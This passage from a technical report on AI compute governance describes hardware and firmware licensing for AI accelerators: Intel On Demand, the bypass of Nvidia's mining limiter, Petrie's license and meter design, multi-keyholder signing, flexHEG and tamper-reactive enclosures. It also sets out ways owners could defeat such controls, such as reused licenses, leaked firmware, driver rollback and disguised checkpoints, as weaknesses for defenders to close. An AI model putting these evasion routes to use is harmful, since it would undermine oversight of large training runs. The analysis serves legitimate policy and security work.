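If the file names another processor, the installation fails with an error message. The server doesn't need an internet connection, because the administrator can download the file on a different computer.

Lenovo also lets a customer move a license when a processor breaks. The customer enters the old and new PPINs on the website and receives a new activation key. But the listed steps don't require proof that the old processor has stopped working or lost its license. A dishonest customer might therefore report a working processor as broken and get two licensed processors while paying for only one license. Lenovo could tolerate a few lost sales, but a regulator that replaced licenses this way could lose track of working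 AI chips.

### Intel's two attempts

In 2010, Intel first tried selling upgrades for chips that customers already owned. The Intel Upgrade Service offered a $50 card with a code for a low-cost Pentium desktop processor. The code unlocked extra cache and hyper-threading, Intel's version of SMT. Intel extended the service to a few more processors in 2011 but ended it that year after widespread criticism.

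Work on a server version was public by September 24, 2021, when an Intel engineer proposed adding support for Software Defined Silicon to Linux (Box, 2021). Linux gained the basic functions in version 5.18 and the meter in version 6.2. *Software Defined Silicon Implementation and Management* (Bartfai-Walcott, 2022), an Intel patent application, describes a license processor that could switch a chip's features off as well as on.

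Intel announced the commercial service under its new name in late 2022 (TweakTown, 2022), shortly before the 4th generation Xeons went on sale in January 2023. Customers could buy a feature permanently or, through a few partners, turn it on and off and pay for the time they used it. The service included an interface for ordering licenses automatically and a software agent for installing them. Lenovo began selling upgrades in August 2023.

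Many customers disliked On Demand. ServeTheHome's *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward* acknowledged the appeal of adding features later but noted that Intel was not discounting the basic processors. Customers could buy separate cards for some of the same jobs, or switch to AMD. One reader compared On Demand to a car with heated seats that work only if the driver pays extra. Another worried that Intel might refuse to renew a subscription, a risk that would be far more serious if the license covered the whole chip.

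On November 10, 2025, Intel archived the online repository for On Demand. TechSpot took this to mean that Intel no longer planned to support the project. Intel had also removed most related documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reported that the newer Xeon 6 processors did not have the feature. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand Troubleshooting*, a help page for a newer server generation, still describes On Demand, although the text may come from an older manual.

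None of these reports quotes an announcement or explanation from Intel. TechRadar attributed the decision to cloud companies that refused to pay for circuits they had already bought, and Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether the program had ever attracted many customers. Nobody cited broken security as the reason, but this is only weak evidence that the lock was strong, because few people may have had a motive to attack it.

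### Temporary capacity on IBM mainframes

IBM's customers have accepted a similar arrangement for much longer. IBM often delivers a mainframe with more processors than the customer has paid for, and an electronic activation record sets how many the machine can use. A bank whose business grows can then buy more capacity without waiting for new hardware.

IBM also sells temporary capacity. A retailer can rent extra processors by the day for a holiday rush, and a customer can buy backup capacity for use when a disaster disables another data center, typically for up to 90 days. Temporary capacity is closer to an operating license than Intel's permanent upgrades are, because the permission covers general computing and expires.

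Mainframe customers have good reasons to cooperate. They save money when they need less capacity, and they depend on IBM for repairs and software, so one caught cheating could lose far more than the price of a few processors. The machine also keeps its permanent capacity when temporary permission ends. An AI company that refused outside control would have less to gain from cooperating, and its chips would stop completely.

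### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's mining limiter shows what can happen when owners do want to remove a restriction. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The company said the driver, chip and firmware worked together to prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

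Within weeks, Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally included internal development code, which lifted the mining limit on the RTX 3060 in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Because the driver was genuine, they did not have to forge a signature or open a chip.

Nvidia put limiters on other cards later that year, and developers of mining software gradually recovered more of the lost speed by finding ways to mine without triggering them. After breaking into Nvidia in February 2022, the Lapsus$ group demanded that the company remove the limiter. In May, the company NiceHash released software that it said restored full mining speed.

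The limiter had to distinguish mining from games and other legitimate work, so miners could try to disguise their mining as something else. A license that limits all work on a chip avoids this problem, and Petrie expected it to be simpler to build for that reason. Owners could still keep any firmware that Nvidia accidentally signed without the license check. Requiring a second organization to review and sign each release would make such a mistake less likely.

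### From optional features to the whole chip

On Demand had several features that multi-party control needs. The processor checked each license itself, each license was tied to one device, and the license file could safely pass through a computer that the owner controlled. Multi-party control would differ mostly in what the license permits and who issues it.

| Question | Intel On Demand | Multi-party control |
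|---|---|---|
| What does a license unlock? | Optional features | The chip's main function |
| What happens without one? | The processor works normally | The chip stops |
| How long does permission last? | Permanently, or while the customer pays for use | Days or weeks |
| Who approves it? | The seller | Several independent keyholders |
| Why might an owner cheat? | To avoid a fee | To train a prohibited model or escape outside control |

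Requiring several signatures would probably be the easiest change to the license check. On Demand stores one 48-byte hash to identify the approved key, so three keyholders' hashes would take 144 bytes. The firmware would have to check each signature and count the valid ones. Preventing the manufacturer from replacing the hashes or changing the firmware on its own would be harder.

Intel considered letting other organizations issue licenses. *Software Defined Silicon Feature Licensing* (Bartfai-Walcott, 2021), another Intel patent application, describes checking an outside company's credentials before authorizing it to license a particular feature. This would let more parties approve licenses, but multi-party control requires several parties to approve the same license.

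Frequent renewal would require larger changes. A company with 20,000 accelerators and weekly licenses would need about a million licenses a year, so ordering and installation would have to be automatic. On Demand needed a power cycle to fully activate a feature, and weekly power cycles would interrupt a long training run. Its memory could also be updated only a limited number of times, because Intel expected each processor to receive only a few licenses. An AI chip would have to accept hundreds of licenses over its life, install each one while running, and record which ones it had used.

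An AI chip controlled by a usage meter would also need to switch features off when the meter reached a limit. Intel's documentation describes counters that rise for billing, but no limit at which they switch a feature off. Tampering with a billing counter would lose Intel some revenue, whereas tampering with a counter that controlled an AI chip could give the owner unlimited computing.

The commercial record provides little evidence of how well a lock would withstand an owner with that much to gain. Intel's customers could legally avoid the fee by buying another company's hardware. If the law required licenses on every advanced AI chip, an owner who objected would have no legal substitute and therefore a stronger reason to break the lock. More determined owners defeated the Nvidia limiter, even though each card earned its owner only a modest income.

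An AI licensing scheme also could not safely end the way On Demand did. A customer who bought a permanent On Demand upgrade should be able to keep using it, because the license is stored in the processor and does not expire. If the keyholders of an AI licensing scheme closed down or lost their keys, every chip would stop when its current license ran out. Owners would need a guarantee that someone else could take over, and the keyholders would have to make sure that no owner could use the takeover procedure to replace them.

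## Adding operating licenses through a firmware update

Intel On Demand processors checked licenses for optional features, but no AI accelerator on the market appears to need a license for its main work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (James Petrie, 2024) contains the most specific plan for adding that requirement to chips already shipped. The proposed firmware would halt an accelerator whenever it had used up the amount of work its license allowed. The firmware relies on security features that many chips already have, so a manufacturer could send it to data centers as an update. CNAS had suggested a similar measure in January 2024 for exports to countries where smuggling was likely, but without a detailed design.

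### The license and the meter

A license in Petrie's design is a small file with four parts.

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Device ID | Stops the owner from using one license on many chips |
| License number | Stops the owner from using a license twice |
| Allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles | Limits how long the chip can work |
| Regulator's signature | Stops anyone from forging or editing the license |

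A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that sets the pace of a chip's circuits. Petrie chose to count cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they closely track how long the chip has been in use. O'Gara and colleagues listed other things to count, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers and energy. These would give more information about the type of work, but Petrie only wanted to switch chips on or off.

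The process goes as follows.

1. Secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a license in the chip's permanent memory. It checks that the device ID matches, that the license number is higher than any used before, and that the allowance is a sensible number. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
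3. If no license passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
4. If a license passes, the firmware records its number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip then works normally.
5. The meter falls with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts, and the firmware looks for another license.

In step 4, the firmware has to record the license before the work begins. Otherwise an owner could cut the power just before it ran out and reuse the license. The drawback is that an honest owner who restarts a chip loses whatever remained of its license.

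### Does the H100 have what it needs?

The design needs firmware verification, rollback protection, and permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie found the first two in Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL. He inferred the third because rollback protection has to store the minimum firmware version somewhere safe.

He could not tell from public documents how much of that memory was free. According to the brief, the external controller provides rollback protection, so the protected memory may be on that separate chip, and the GPU's own firmware may be unable to write to it. Hopper GPUs can also set some fuses after leaving the factory, but Nvidia has not said how many of those fuses are spare.

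Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six, and that deployment could follow within a year. He called the development estimate rough because he did not know the details of the chips. A version with stronger hardware would take two to four years, but it could use the same license files, so regulators would not have to rebuild their approval process.

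More than two years later, there is no public sign that anyone has built the firmware. Ansari rated licensing based on existing commercial security features as "near-term", but put a version that could withstand serious adversaries a step lower, at "requires R&D". Two related projects have produced working designs:

- Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, added an off-switch to two GPU designs. The circuit authenticates a 64-byte message and rejects repeats. Each check takes about 1,376 cycles, less than a microsecond at the H100's usual speed. But this is new circuitry, and it switches the chip off when a message arrives, so an owner who blocked the message could keep working.
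- The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* describes a prototype for lending an AI model to another company. The model runs in protected memory on an Intel CPU, which reports how much the borrower uses it and lets the lender shut it down. This controls one model, and the borrower can run anything else on the same machine.

Neither project tested whether Nvidia's existing firmware and fuses can support a license. Nvidia could find out fairly quickly, but outsiders cannot install experimental firmware on an H100 unless Nvidia signs it.

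### How long 100 fuses last

Nvidia gives the H100 PCIe card a top clock speed of 1,755 MHz. At a round 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, Petrie's example license lasts just under a week:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The firmware must keep a record of each used license, even after a power cut. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for this record because an owner could save a copy of the memory and restore it later to reuse a license. Petrie suggested using unused fuses instead and guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them.

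In the simplest scheme, each license sets one fuse. With 100 spare fuses and the example license, the chip would run out of licenses after 681 days. A binary counter could count much further with the same number of bits, but it has to turn ones back into zeros, which fuses cannot do.

The table shows how many fuses a chip would need for five years of continuous use.

| License length | Cycles at 1.7 GHz | Fuses needed for five years |
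|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1,826 |
| 6.8 days | 10¹⁵ | 269 |
| 18.3 days | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 100 |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 61 |

So a chip with 100 spare fuses needs licenses of about 18 days to run for five years, or slightly longer if it ever restarts. If it restarted 20 times in that period, at random moments, it would waste about ten licenses' worth of operating time, and each license would have to last about 20 days. A fault that made the chip restart repeatedly could use up all its fuses and leave it permanently unusable.

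In eighteen days, 20,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ useful operations if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ per second, a plausible rate for training. This is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Keyholders who became alarmed the day after issuing a license might therefore be unable to stop a very large training run before it finished.

### Answering a fresh challenge

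Petrie also described a way to avoid the fuses. Each time the chip starts or runs out of allowance, it puts a new nonce in a request. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, which signs it if the chip is on its approved list. An old license will not match the new nonce, so the chip does not need to store a record of which licenses it has used.

Licenses could then last a day or even an hour. The H100 presumably has a suitable random number generator already, since it needs one to agree on encryption keys in confidential computing mode. But the generator has to resist tampering, because an owner who could make it repeat a number could reuse an old license.

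The drawback is that the regulator must be reachable at every restart. After a power cut at a data center with 20,000 GPUs, no GPU could resume work until the regulator had signed its request. A computer could sign all the requests quickly, but it would have to hold the private key and stay connected, which makes the key easier to steal. With numbered licenses, the regulator could sign a month's supply on a computer that never connects to the internet.

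For multi-party control, the fresh challenge is probably the better choice. It removes the guesswork about spare fuses, and it makes short licenses possible.

### Requiring two signatures out of three

With one regulator, the firmware contains one public key and accepts any license with a valid signature from it. To require two of three keyholders, the manufacturer would put three public keys in the firmware and change the signature check to something like this:

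```
approvals = 0
for each key in (regulator, auditor, agency):
    if the license has a valid signature from this key:
        approvals = approvals + 1
accept the license only if approvals is 2 or more
```

The loop goes through the keys instead of the signatures because, if the firmware only counted valid signatures, the auditor could sign the same license twice and pass the check. Both signatures must also cover the whole license, including the device ID and the allowance. Otherwise, an owner might combine the auditor's approval of a one-day request with the regulator's approval of a different request for a month.

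Requiring two parties to sign each license is a small change. With a common elliptic-curve method, a public key and a signature each take about 64 bytes, so the firmware grows by 128 bytes of keys and a few lines of code, and each license grows by 64 bytes. Even if the extra check took a full second, it would take up less than 0.0002% of the working time of a chip with weekly licenses. The meter and the halt stay the same. The chip still issues a fresh random number as a challenge, but two parties now sign it.

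Issuing the licenses would take more effort. O'Gara and colleagues listed systems for multi-party licensing among the topics that still need research. With weekly licenses, 20,000 chips would need 40,000 signatures a week, two for each chip, which is too many for people to review individually. Staff at each keyholder would more likely approve a list of chips and conditions, and a computer would sign requests that match them.

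### The manufacturer can remove the check

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the key for signing compute licenses is the real authority. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer's firmware-signing key ranks above the license keys, because the keyholders' public keys are part of the firmware and only the manufacturer's signature protects that firmware from change. Nvidia could sign a version that accepts one approval instead of two, replaces the three public keys with its own, or has no license check, and every H100 would run it.

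Petrie did not want manufacturers to decide who gets a license, partly because they might fear bad publicity if they refused a customer. He suggested that regulators sign the licenses and manufacturers only deliver them. This arrangement works only while the manufacturer cooperates.

An accident could also remove the licensing requirement, just as one of Nvidia's own test drivers accidentally removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia would surely keep test versions of the licensing firmware that skip the check, and a single leaked copy, if signed, would let people run the chips without a license.

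Nvidia also has to want the scheme. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that kill switches create single points of failure and violate basic principles of cybersecurity. Requiring several keyholders partly answers this objection because no party could switch off the chips alone, but a flaw in the license check could still affect every chip at once. So far Nvidia has required location reports from some cloud companies but has not required licenses.

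### Requiring outsiders to sign updates

The obvious remedy is to require keyholders to approve firmware as well as licenses. Nvidia could write firmware that rejects any update not signed by at least two keyholders. This would protect against accidental releases, because a test version that no keyholder had signed would not install in the normal way.

A license requirement added through a firmware update would not bind Nvidia. When an H100 restarts, its boot ROM checks for Nvidia's signature but not for the keyholders' approval. If Nvidia and an owner found a way to install new firmware without that approval, the boot ROM would start it. To bind Nvidia, the rule for accepting updates has to be in the part of the chip that no update can change, as the check for the owner's signature is in Caliptra.

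Existing chips might support a different arrangement, in which Nvidia splits its signing key with other parties. A threshold signature would prevent Nvidia from signing firmware alone and would require no changes to the chip. But Nvidia has had the whole key for years, so the other keyholders would have to trust that it had destroyed every copy. Firmware that Nvidia signed earlier would also remain valid unless rollback protection blocked it.

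It would be more convincing if the parties generated a new key together, so that nobody ever held all of it, and Nvidia then revoked the old one. This depends on whether H100s can be updated to accept a new key after they leave the factory, which Nvidia has not published.

Whichever method they used, the keyholders would need to read the code before signing, because an update could contain a hidden way around the license check or change the rules for accepting later updates.

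### Publishing every release

A public log makes secret firmware harder to use. The manufacturer adds a hash of each release to the log, which anyone can copy and nobody can edit without being noticed. The device starts only firmware that comes with a proof that its hash is in the log. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

At least one hardware project, a small open-source device called ArmoredWitness, already works this way. Its start-up code checks both the signatures and the proof of logging before it launches the next stage. The proofs are stored beside the firmware, so the device can check them offline. Anyone can rebuild the firmware from its source code and compare the result. transparency-dev's *armored witness boot* extends the logging requirement to the bootloader, the program that starts the rest of the firmware.

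A dishonest log operator could show one list to the device and another to the public. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposed that many independent witnesses sign each statement before devices accept it. A thief with the manufacturer's key would then have to show the forged firmware to the witnesses, who would probably expose it. The keyholders could serve as witnesses for each other.

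But witnesses only confirm that they have seen a release. If Nvidia openly published firmware without a license check, the log would record it and the chips would run it. Nvidia's firmware is also closed-source, so an outsider who saw a new hash could not tell whether the release fixed a bug or removed the check. And a logging rule in the firmware has the same weakness as a co-signing rule, because Nvidia could sign a version that ignores it.

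Logs would still be useful against a secret order or a dishonest employee, where the manufacturer as a whole does not want to cheat. In other cases, they would serve as a warning to the keyholders, who would need another way to respond.

### Fixing the rules in hardware

In a 2025 follow-up, Petrie put the public keys directly into the chip's wiring, where no firmware update can replace them. This blocks the manufacturer's easiest way around the licenses. The manufacturer could still build a weakness into the next generation of chips, but it could no longer free chips it had already sold from the license requirement.

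Permanent rules cannot be corrected if they turn out to be wrong. If two of the three keyholders lost their keys, or a government withdrew from the agreement, the chip could not accept replacements, and no one could repair a flaw in the check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favored rules that can be updated, because both AI and the needs of its regulators are changing quickly.

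A sensible compromise is to fix only one rule in hardware, which is who must sign a change, and leave everything else in firmware. An update cannot add that hardware rule to the H100, so for chips already in use, the keyholders can limit the owner but have to trust Nvidia.

### Stockpiles and outages

Owners will want spare licenses so that a missed delivery does not stop their work. But a company with ten unused weekly licenses per chip could ignore the keyholders for more than two months. Petrie proposed requiring attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before it gets more. If keyholders allowed each chip one license in use and one in reserve, the chip could run for at most two weeks after they stopped signing. Nvidia's current attestation reports have no field for licenses, so the update would have to add one.

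Fresh challenges make it harder to stockpile licenses, because an owner cannot get an answer to a random number the chip has not yet generated. The firmware should also limit how much allowance the meter can hold, or an owner could request a new license every hour and let the allowances add up.

The same reserve determines how long a site can keep running without contact. Keyholders could make an outage less damaging by letting unlicensed chips do a little work. Ansari described an earlier proposal in which a GPU without a license drops to 1% of its performance. At that level, 20,000 GPUs would do the work of 200, enough to save a training run's progress and look for the fault. Petrie and colleagues suggested always allowing a basic set of safe actions, but the firmware would then have to recognize those actions.

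Petrie warned that destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommended storing encrypted backups in different places. He also suggested using separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not affect every batch.

### Chips that never get the update

Nvidia could load the licensing firmware on new chips at the factory and set rollback protection to block older versions. Chips already in data centers would keep running without licenses until their owners installed the update, and few owners would do so voluntarily. Petrie proposed requiring the update by law where possible. Otherwise, owners who declined it could lose their warranty or easier export approvals for future chips.

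An owner who already had enough chips could ignore these penalties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects a significant share of the world's computing to remain outside any such scheme during the transition, though that share would fall as new chips replace old ones. O'Gara and colleagues considered methods that work on existing hardware especially valuable because manufacturers sell more unlicensed chips every month.

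If Nvidia put the license check in the GSP's firmware, even an owner who had installed the update might be able to undo it by returning to an older driver.

### Tampering and firmware flaws

Licensing firmware would depend on circuits designed for other purposes. Ansari noted that the performance counters in current chips are accessible through firmware and exist for debugging, so they were not designed to stop an owner from falsifying their readings. Petrie suggested comparing several meters and canceling the rest of the license if their readings differ.

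He acknowledged in 2025 that the firmware version could fail if a sophisticated attacker physically disabled one critical part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise described firmware licensing as quick to introduce but open to tampering by well-funded groups. He had originally argued that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Unannounced inspections would add to the risk for a company that wanted to stay hidden, but not for a government that no longer cared about being discovered.

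Flaws in the firmware itself are more worrying because an attacker can easily copy the method. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reported that hobbyists had used a firmware exploit to remove a limit on AI performance from three generations of consumer cards. This does not establish that the H100 has a similar flaw, but the limit had lasted for years on cards that millions of people own, and the hobbyists had far less money than an AI company. Petrie wanted independent researchers to attack the licensing firmware before its release and be rewarded for any flaws they found.

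## Designs that need new hardware

Firmware licensing depends on a single check, so an attacker who defeats it can use the whole chip. The manufacturer can also sign firmware that omits the check. New hardware could make the check harder to remove by repeating it across the chip, moving it to a separate processor that outsiders can inspect, or sealing it in an enclosure that reacts to tampering.

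### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

In 2025, Petrie proposed building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each accelerator. Each block performs a simple operation that the chip needs, such as sending data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. The block stops performing this operation without a current license.

Each license is issued in response to a fresh challenge, as in one version of Petrie's firmware design, but here every block generates its own nonce and keeps its own allowance. A processor on the chip collects the nonces for the owner to forward, then passes the signed licenses back to the blocks. This path needs little protection, because each block verifies the signature on its license with a public key fixed in its wiring. A block halts when its allowance runs out, and the chip can then no longer calculate correctly.

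Petrie left multi-party approval to future work. A block could presumably check two keyholders' signatures one after the other with the same circuit, so a two-of-three rule would take more time but little extra space. With 20,000 chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses per block each day, each signing keyholder would have to produce 40 million signatures a day, or about 460 per second.

Each block would have just under 40,000 transistors, including a compact signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks would have about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. They would probably use little power, since they rarely check licenses, but Petrie gave no figure for power or price and reported no simulation or prototype. The nearest working example is the off-switch that Forzani added to two GPU designs, but it is a single circuit rather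 than thousands.

An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the operations they perform. Someone who could safely bypass a block 99% of the time would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of safely bypassing 1,000 of them. But this protection disappears if one method, such as exploiting a flaw in the signature circuit, works on every block. Petrie therefore suggested mixing several kinds of block in each chip.

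| Kind of block | What a valid license contains | What the block can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | A signature on a random nonce | Stored secrets |
| Counter | A signature on the block's ID and a rising number | A random number generator |
| Shared key | A code computed with a key stored in the block | Public-key signatures |
| Secret bits | 50 bits, chosen at random from 10,000 stored in the block | Any cryptography |

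The last two kinds are less suited to keyholders who distrust each other, because someone has to load the secrets at the factory and give the keyholders copies. Anyone who kept another copy could issue licenses.

Auditors would also have to check the chip's layout for routes that avoid the blocks, because an owner could rewrite programs to use only those routes.

### A separate processor on the data path

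Basic embedded off-switches can only allow all work or block all of it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes hardware that could also enforce rules about the work, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The design, called flexHEG, puts each accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which checks whether the work follows the rules.

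Nvidia keeps its GPU designs secret, but a small separate processor could be open-source, like Caliptra, so that keyholders could inspect it. They could also use three processors, each from a different manufacturer, and follow the majority, so that one dishonest manufacturer could not decide the result. However, someone could divert accelerators before the factory attaches the separate processor, so the accelerators would have to be designed not to work without it.

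In the "Interlock" version, the guarantee processor sits on a path that the accelerator's data must take, so it can read and block the traffic instead of having to trust the accelerator's reports. It can also encrypt the traffic so that only approved machines can use it. How difficult this is depends on which path the processor controls. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimated that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte and compared this with the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second.

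| Path | Data per second | Encryption work, as a share of the H100's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| NVLink, between nearby GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| PCIe, to the host and network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could take over this work, but they would need space and power of their own.

### Building it into a network card

The slowest path is also the easiest for an outside company to reach. Operators can replace the network cards in their servers, and Amazon puts its own cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends the network card as the most promising place for a third party to start.

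The company would add a guarantee processor to a card. This processor would control the encryption keys and have access to a buffer that the traffic passes through. Before a training run, the operator would list the machines that need to communicate. Each card would check that list with the keyholders or against a stored list of public keys, then send its encryption key only to approved machines. If the keyholders refused, the servers could not exchange readable data.

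This would strongly restrict a training run that needs thousands of servers, but only weakly restrict a single server. The host can still give work to its own GPUs, and traffic over NVLink never reaches the network card, so the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 could keep working together. The owner could also install an ordinary card unless an enclosure or an inspector prevented it. Large cloud companies have their own network hardware and software, which they would be reluctant to replace.

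### Counting computation across many chips

A limit on training computation has to cover every chip that contributed to the model, but adding the chips' totals can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends back its result with a combined total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

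Interlocks could avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each accelerator and sending the whole log with the data. The receiver would keep the higher number for each entry.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

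A's log now adds up to the correct 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would take only about 30 megabytes. The Interlock would still need a reliable count from its own accelerator, which it could get from performance counters, the programs sent to the chip or, less precisely, power use.

A developer might try to restart the count by saving a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data. The Interlock could therefore accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or could confirm it was at least three months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine three-month waits between them, which would take more than two years.

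A developer could also split a model into parts that rarely communicate and train each separately, under the limit. Petrie and colleagues expected this to make the model less capable and suggested adjusting the limit to account for this.

### Changing the rules by vote

The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough keyholders had signed them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes sample code for this check and suggests different thresholds for different changes. With five keyholders, for example, four might have to approve new software, while three could adjust a computation limit within an agreed range.

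An update could also change the list of keyholders. In this example, any four could remove the fifth, so a government that expected to be outvoted might insist on a veto, or on a rule that no update can change.

Owners might not install stricter rules. To prevent this, each operating license could name the oldest acceptable software version, and the processor would block the accelerator if the installed version was older. That would let the keyholders impose ever stricter rules, so Petrie and colleagues proposed letting owners return at any time to a permanent basic set of rules, perhaps only a limit on how many chips can work together. But if someone found a flaw in the basic set, the keyholders could not force owners to fix it.

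### Enclosures that react to tampering

Banks already rely on tamper-resistant hardware. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes modules that encrypt customers' PINs in bank server farms, cash machines and some payment terminals.

In an advanced module, a fine mesh of conducting wire runs through the walls of the enclosure, and a circuit constantly measures its resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the wall changes the measurement, which causes the module to erase its secret keys. A battery keeps the circuit running when the power is off. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, and unusual voltages or temperatures. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell modules certified at the highest of four levels in the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken these modules, although someone broke an older IBM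 one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* judged that a state could probably defeat even the best modules, at an unknown cost per device.

Erasing the keys makes a stolen bank module useless, because the keys are what the thief wants. Someone who opens an accelerator wants its computing power, which does not depend on a secret. The enclosure therefore has to disable the chip as well. There are several ways to do this:

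- Antifuses are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. The designer could spread thousands or millions of them through the chip so that closing them stops its circuits from working.
- Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage into the chip. This would not require changes to the chip itself.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns intensely when ignited, could destroy the chip with heat.

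Some researchers want to derive a key from the enclosure's electrical properties. Any damage to the enclosure would change the key, so the device could no longer decrypt the firmware it needs. This works without a battery, but one leaked copy of the unencrypted firmware could let an attacker make every opened chip work again.

A tamper-evident enclosure would be simpler, since it probably needs no battery and no way to disable the chip. Seals and cameras might be enough where inspectors visit regularly.

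### Large, hot machines that need repairs

A bank module is small and produces little heat, whereas a single Nvidia B200 can produce 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated what would happen if a solid copper wall 2 centimeters thick covered a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimeters:

temperature difference = (700 × 0.02) ÷ (401 × 0.00082) ≈ 43 °C

Here 401 is copper's thermal conductivity, and the other figures are in watts, meters and square meters. If the outside of the wall stayed at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 63 °C, and a 1,200-watt chip of the same size would be at about 93 °C. Designers could instead let air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, or run liquid in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside. Each opening for air, liquid or cables gives an attacker another possible way in.

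Small enclosures would be easier to keep sealed because they would need fewer repairs. If each GPU had a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight would have a 34% chance of at least one failure, and one with 72 would have a 98% chance. Opening an enclosure for every repair would create regular opportunities to tamper. The operator could install spare GPUs and leave the broken ones inside, but would have to pay for the spares. However, an enclosure around a whole standard rack would be quicker to develop, because it would not have to fit closely around each new accelerator.

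### How long it would take and what it would cost

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could add adequate protection in 18 months to four years. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting blog post from early 2026, the full CNAS report gives a longer estimate of four to eight years for chips that resist state-level attacks. The post subtracts a year for recent progress and adds three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centers.

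| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Development by leading chip companies | 1.5–4 years |
| *Technical Options* | Tamper-evident enclosures for existing data centers | 1–3 years |
| *Technical Options* | A complete flexHEG system, if integration is easy | 2–4 years |
| *Technical Options* | Hardware built into new chips, until these displace older ones | 3.7–7.9 years |
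| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-proof chips in major data centers, counting from early 2026 | 6–12 years |

The estimates differ mainly because some cover only the time until the technology is ready, while others include the years it takes to replace older chips. They also assume different attackers, and CNAS assumed that chip companies would do the work, which has mostly not happened.

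New chips could replace current ones fairly quickly if the supply keeps growing fast. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* relies on research by Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, the chips in use today would provide only about 8% of the total in three years. If growth slowed, the older chips would matter for longer.

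The same report estimates that a third-party flexHEG project would cost $10 million to $100 million. Its estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts into a working system.

Actual funding has been much smaller. The 2024 proposal described a proof of concept costing less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. Its designers did not expect this version to meet all the security requirements. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but no flexHEG project was active by early 2026. The post attributes this to high costs and weak commercial demand. It also mentions two startups working on parts of the problem: Tamper Sec, which is developing physical protection for existing servers, and Earendil,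 which is developing a way to destroy hardware instantly when someone tampers with it.

### Objections to built-in stops

A guarantee processor can see and control almost everything an accelerator does, so a hacker who took it over could steal a model or shut down a data center. Petrie and colleagues replied that the processor should be as simple as possible and open to public testing, and that its encryption would block some existing attacks. This answer is reasonable for software that the keyholders can update, but not for hardwired security blocks.

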